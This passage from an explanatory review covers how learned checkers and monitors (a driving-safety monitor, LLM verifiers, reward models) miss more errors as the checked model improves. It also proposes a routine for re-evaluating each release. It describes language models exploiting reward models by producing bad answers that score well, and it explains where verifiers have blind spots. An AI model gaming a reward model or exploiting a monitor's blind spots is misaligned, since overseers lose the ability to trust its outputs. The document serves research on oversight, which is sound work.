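| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 25% → 40% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 26% → 40% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

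With twice the vehicles, C5 alone crashed 26% less often than C2 alone, but 18% more often when both had the monitor. The monitor's miss rate was 1.6 times as high for C5 as for C2, which outweighed C5's lower crash rate without the monitor (0.74 × 1.6 ≈ 1.18). With the monitor, C5 was still safer than C1, the earliest controller, in all four settings, so more training did not always make the car less safe.

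Removing crashes can't by itself explain an increase with the monitor on, so C5 must have crashed in some ways that C2 did not, or did less often. This may be partly because every trip ended at the first crash. A safer controller drove further and so met situations that C2 never reached.

Measuring the controller's crash rate and the monitor's miss rate separately and multiplying them takes far less testing than counting rare accidents, but the miss rate has to be measured on the same controller. Averaged over the four settings, C5's crash rate multiplied by the monitor's miss rate on C2 gives a prediction of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the true figure of 0.174.

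Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the problem can happen, but say it doesn't show how common the problem is in real vehicles. Their car was immature, and even C5 crashed every two to four kilometres without the monitor. They used only one series of controllers and recommend repeating the training to find out how often a monitor gets worse. Their method also let the monitor prevent crashes but never cause them, as it might by braking hard in front of another car.

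This monitor had no training on C2's failures. A checker trained on such failures could depend even more on the old controller, because its training emphasised that controller's mistakes. But it might have learned causes of failure that the new controller shares.

### Stronger language models make errors that are harder to catch

Experiments with language models have found a similar rise in miss rates. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge all the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. These are the figures Gupta and Joshi cite.

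These figures cover only problems that every generator got wrong at least once, so the problems were not simply harder for one generator than another. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker generators made more superficial errors, such as self-contradictions. Stronger ones often made a mistake early and then reasoned consistently from it, which made the wrong solution look sound.

GPT-4o improved the results of the strongest generators about as much as the smaller Qwen2.5-7B did, and neither improved them by much. Checking helped more with weaker generators, and it nearly closed the gap between two models. On one set of mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B, but only 2.5 points more accurate among the solutions that GPT-4o accepted.

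These verifiers were general-purpose models, not specially trained on the generators' failures. They also accepted more of the correct answers as generators got stronger, so part of the higher miss rate may come from a greater tendency to accept well-written solutions. A checker with an adjustable threshold could catch some of those missed errors, but it would also raise more false alarms.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, found the same trend within one family of models. They studied a *cascade*, in which a cheap model answers first, a verifier judges the answer, and a second model answers instead if the verifier rejects it. They kept GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and varied the cheap model from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, the miss rate rose from 0.12 for the smallest model (95% interval 0.08 to 0.17) to 0.55 for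 the 14-billion-parameter model (0.44 to 0.66). The three largest models had miss rates too close to tell apart.

The larger models also made fewer errors, so the miss rates alone don't show whether coincident failures rose. Each model answered 300 problems and got between about 70 and 170 wrong. If the smallest model made about 170 errors and the 14-billion-parameter model about 75, the verifier missed roughly 20 of the smallest model's errors and 41 of the larger model's. By this rough estimate, coincident failures doubled as the checked model improved.

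A stronger verifier can lower the miss rate again. When a cheap 7-billion-parameter model answered harder mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini missed 42% of its errors and GPT-4.1 missed only about 5%. Rajput and colleagues object that GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, which removes most of the cascade's cost saving. But the cheap model was wrong 39% of the time, so about four in five of those rejections were justified. GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected about 9% of all answers, or 15% of the correct ones. It is therefore a good checker for someone who values safety over savings, though the model it checks is poor.

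When the checked model changes for reasons unrelated to the checker, coincident failures can become more or less common, and the next checker needs examples of the new model's errors. These take little effort to collect if each input has a single correct label. The developer runs the new model on labelled inputs it hasn't trained on and records its mistakes. Errors in written solutions and computer programs are harder to collect, because someone usually has to judge each new output unless a program or an answer key can do so. The old examples are still correctly labelled, but some of them show errors that the new model seldom makes.

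### Training the checked model on the checker's alarms

A developer may also use the checker's alarms to improve the checked model. Each rejected output, paired with a better answer, becomes a training example. But this process doesn't correct errors that the checker accepts, because it can't distinguish them from correct answers.

Rajput and colleagues tried such a loop with a 7-billion-parameter model on the school mathematics problems. The verifier's estimate of the error rate in the final answers stayed near 3% in every round, but the true rate, measured against the answer key, was between 14% and 32%. The estimate treats every accepted answer as correct, so it leaves out the errors the verifier misses.

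The loop made the checked model worse. Without training, its true error rate stayed near 13%. Training on the rejected problems degraded the model whichever replacement model supplied the answers, and repeated rounds eventually broke its output format. Each training run happened only once, though the gap between 3% and the true error rate is probably too large to be an accident of one run. The experiment also can't show what happens when the loop improves the checked model.

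Rajput and colleagues answer that question with a simple mathematical model. Let d₀ be the initial share of inputs with errors that the checker catches, and b₀ the share with errors that it misses. Repeated training removes all of d₀. Some of what the model learns also fixes missed errors, by an amount γ for each unit of caught errors removed. The coincident-failure rate therefore ends at

b₀ − γd₀

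unless that is below zero. With no such spillover, γ = 0 and coincident failures stay where they started. Meanwhile the miss rate rises to 100%, because only missed errors remain.

In a simulation where training did improve the model, coincident failures started at 33.4% of inputs (b₀), and d₀ was 10.3%. After eight rounds, coincident failures had fallen by a quarter, to 24.9%, even though nobody had labelled any of them. This gives a γ of about 0.83, a large spillover. The miss rate still rose from 76% to 82%. When the loop also used accepted outputs as examples of correct answers, coincident failures fell only to 29.6%, because some of those examples were wrong.

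The floor appears only in this simulation, whose design almost guarantees it. The simulated checker accepts everything in a fixed region of inputs, so errors there never enter the training data. A real checker's weaknesses also depend on the output, so they would change as the model changed.

Training against a fixed checker doesn't always lead to more missed failures. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robots that learned to get higher scores from a fixed verifier trained to recognise success at one task. Over six runs, the success rate rose by an average of 15.8 points, and failures in which the robot handled the wrong object did not increase (the change was −1.2 ± 2.6 points). The verifier gave these failures low scores, so training steered the robots away from them. The result covers one known kind of failure that the verifier could already recognise, so it doesn't address the worry about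 kinds that a verifier can't recognise.

The source of the correctness labels also matters. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a generator revises its answers using comments from a fixed verifier, but its reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, so it still loses the reward if the verifier accepts a wrong answer. A fixed checker can therefore be used in training without its misses going unnoticed, as long as the labels come from another source.

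The current checker's alarms can't be used to train a better checker unless people label them. People also have to label some outputs that the current checker accepted, as with failures collected from logs.

### Training both networks in turn

If both networks keep learning, the checker can adapt to failures the checked model has developed since the last round. The closest well-studied case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. A *reward model* learns from people's preferences to score answers, and a language model then trains to get higher scores. After enough training, the language model often produces bad answers that score well, which are the counterpart of coincident failures.

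Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the process for four rounds. In each round, the current language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a larger reward model, standing in for human judges, chose the better answer in each pair. They then trained a small reward model on those choices and trained the language model against it.

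After one round, a language model that moved far from its starting point got a negative true score, while the small reward model still gave it a high score. Later rounds prevented this collapse, and the gap between the two scores narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some of the gap remained after four.

Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting the language model from its original state in every round. When they continued from the latest version instead, the model usually could not recover from bad behavior it had learned while training against an earlier reward model. Developers of a deployed model usually want to keep building on it, so they may benefit less from retraining the checker. The language model had only 410 million parameters and the reward models at most 160 million, so the number of useful rounds could differ at larger scale.

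*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) compares a fixed verifier with one that trains alongside the generator. It counts both wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected as mistakes. The fixed verifier made more and more mistakes as the generator improved, while the updated verifier made fewer. But the combined count can fall while the miss rate (the share of wrong answers accepted) rises, so a developer would need to measure the two kinds of mistake separately.

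Some systems run this cycle without outside labels. In *CoVerRL* (2026), one model both writes and checks solutions. The most common answer among its attempts becomes a provisional label, which the model discards if its own check rejects it. This can work when most attempts are right. But if most attempts agree on a wrong answer and the check accepts it, the model learns that answer as correct in both roles. The cycle then reinforces the shared error, and neither role has information that could reveal it.

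The theory of verifiers that learn from their mistakes helps explain which labels are worth collecting. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) analyses a verifier that judges reasoning step by step and learns the right answer after each mistake. Suppose one of 1,024 candidate rules is correct. If the verifier follows the majority of the rules that still fit the evidence, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most 10 mistakes.

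Some of those mistakes may be misses. A learner that must never accept a wrong step has to reject a step whenever any remaining rule would. Each false alarm may then eliminate only one rule, and in the worst case the learner raises 1,023 false alarms. If it may accept one wrong step, the bound falls to 44 mistakes in total. Insisting on zero misses while a checker is still learning can therefore cause a very large number of false alarms.

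These limits hold for any sequence of examples, so they still apply after the checked model is updated. But they assume that the checker gets a correct label after every mistake, including mistakes on accepted outputs, and that one of the candidate rules is perfect. Developers of large neural checkers can't count on both conditions being met.

Balcan and colleagues also prove that it can matter which verifier was used to collect the training data. They construct a generator that, after the verifier wrongly rejects a correct step, proposes an error it would otherwise rarely make. Records collected with a perfect verifier almost never contain that error, because a perfect verifier never rejects a correct step.

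With m training examples, a learner that relies on such records either rejects a substantial share of correct steps or accepts wrong ones at a rate of at least order d/m, where d is the VC dimension of the verifiers. A learner that trains on the results of its own decisions lowers the rate of wrong acceptances to roughly 1/m, ignoring logarithmic factors. The generator in this proof can react to feedback but doesn't learn. The lesson for developers is to collect new data with the current checker running and to label some of what it accepts.

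### Replacing failures, accumulating them or adding a checker

After updating the checked model, the developer has an old set of failures and a new one. They could retrain the checker on the new set alone or on both sets. They could also keep the old checker and add a second one, trained on the updated model's failures that the old checker missed.

Wolf and colleagues found that training each reward model on the data from all rounds worked clearly better than using only the latest round's data. But by the fourth round, the accumulated dataset was four times as large. When they sampled from all rounds and kept the size constant, the advantage was slight. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from having more data rather than from including old failures in particular.

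If a new failure set replaces the old one and contains no examples of an old problem, the checker can lose its ability to catch that problem, and a later update to the checked model may bring it back. Just Train Twice showed a similar effect within a single training run, where frequent changes to the error set lowered accuracy on the worst group.

Accumulating data also has limits. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, analyse a process in which people find all of the current model's errors, add them to the data, and train a new model. If every training run reaches an error rate of at most ε on its own data, and the initial data resemble the inputs that matter, then a majority vote of the first three models has an error rate of order ε², as in Schapire's construction. Further rounds don't guarantee a larger improvement.

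The reason is forgetting. With equal weights, the original data and t batches of failures each make up 1/(t + 1) of the training data, so a model with an overall error rate of 5% could be wrong on 15% of one batch after two rounds and 55% after ten. Repeating the process and combining the resulting models can lower the error to order ε³, but it takes many more training runs.

This is a worst case, and accumulation can do better in practice. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), people spent 20 rounds writing examples to fool a model. Their success rate stayed roughly constant against a model that never changed but fell against one the researchers updated after each round.

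Accumulating training data across rounds also makes sense when expert labels are expensive. *OPV* (2025) describes a verifier for long mathematical solutions. After each round of expert annotation, its developers add the new labels to the dataset and retrain the verifier, which then helps choose the solutions experts label next. Before the reinforcement learning stage, they remove cases that even experts find ambiguous and obvious errors that would teach the verifier little.

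A reasonable compromise is to keep every old failure in the checker's training data but apply the upweight factor λ only to errors the current model still makes. The checker would still train on old problems, but not mostly on them. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Adding a second checker leaves the old one's weights unchanged, so the old one keeps what it learned. If an alarm from either checker counts, the pair catches every error the old checker caught alone. But their false alarms add up, so both need higher alarm thresholds to keep the false-alarm rate the same, and the old checker then misses more errors.

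The closest tests give mixed results. In the simulation by Rajput and colleagues, four verifiers with independent weaknesses lowered the miss rate from 76% to 40% and the final coincident-failure rate from 25% to 14%, but required four times as much checking. Real checkers trained on related data would be less independent. Wolf and colleagues kept the reward models from all rounds and used the lowest of their scores, which resembles raising an alarm if any checker flags a problem. With the larger reward models, this worked almost as well as training one model on all the data.

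Coincident failures, where the existing model errs and its checker misses the error, are also rare and hard to label. If they occur on 1% of inputs, collecting 1,000 of them takes about 100,000 labelled examples. Some of the collected failures can also be correct answers with wrong labels. In the earlier example, the apparent failures were 294 real errors and 200 such answers. If a checker catches 80% of the real errors and raises false alarms on 5% of the mislabelled correct answers, about 59 real errors and 190 correct answers remain, so 76% of the apparent coincident failures are correct answers.

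Shirali and colleagues prove that a process that keeps adding errors concentrates on mislabelled examples. For most developers, the better default is therefore to accumulate failures and retrain one checker. Adding another checker makes sense when people have confirmed a group of missed failures by hand and the old checker still misses them after retraining.

### A routine for every release

A new version of either network makes a new pair, and so does a new alarm threshold. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers have to assess the whole system again after every change to the learned component. The following routine does that with a limited number of labels:

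1. Freeze the new checked model, the checker and the threshold.
2. Run the pair on a stored set of old failures. Count how many errors have returned and how many of those the checker misses.
3. Run the pair on a random sample of recent inputs, and separate the outputs that the checker accepts from those that raise an alarm.
4. Have people label a random sample from each group without seeing the checker's decision. A program or an answer key can replace them if it is reliable.
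5. Calculate the coincident-failure rate, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, and compare them with the previous release.
6. If coincident failures have increased beyond an agreed limit, hold back the update or retrain the checker, then start again with new samples.
7. Add the confirmed failures to the collection, and keep some of them out of all training for later use in step 2.

Suppose the checker accepts 90% of outputs, and people review a sample of 1,000 accepted outputs and find errors in 20. The coincident-failure rate is 0.9 × 2%, or 1.8%. If 40% of the flagged outputs are wrong, the checker catches errors on 0.1 × 40%, or 4%, of all inputs. The miss rate is then 1.8 / (1.8 + 4), or 31%, and the false-alarm rate is 0.1 × 60%, or 6%. Without the sample, the developer would know about only the errors that the checker caught.

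With only twenty errors, the true error rate among accepted outputs could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3% to 3.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% between releases, a developer needs about 3,800 labelled outputs from each release. Testing both releases on the same inputs usually reduces that number. If people find no errors in 3,000 accepted outputs, the true rate is probably below 0.1%.

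The labels must not come from the checker or a closely related model, or the estimate will repeat the mistake behind the 3% figure in the cascade. The sample also has to be random. Reviewing only the outputs the checker was least sure about finds more errors per label, but it can't give the miss rate unless the developer corrects for how the outputs were chosen.

Random samples are better for measuring a checker than for retraining it. In Rajput and colleagues' simulation, labelling a random 40% of items and training on the results lowered coincident failures only from 25% to 22%, because most of the labels went to items the checker already judged correctly. A developer can find failures for training by looking at uncertain cases, user complaints or generated variations, and leave those cases out when measuring the checker.

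The stored failures in step 2 can't supply the miss rate either, because they are a selection of past problems. They show whether an old problem has come back. If either network trained on those exact examples, a good result may only mean that it memorised them, so some have to stay out of training. The set should also include correct outputs that once raised false alarms, because otherwise a checker could pass by flagging more outputs overall.

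This routine is enough for most updates. When the checked model has a new architecture or is used in a new setting, the developer should also repeat the test with whole families of failures withheld, because a sample of recent inputs contains few of the situations the system has not yet encountered.
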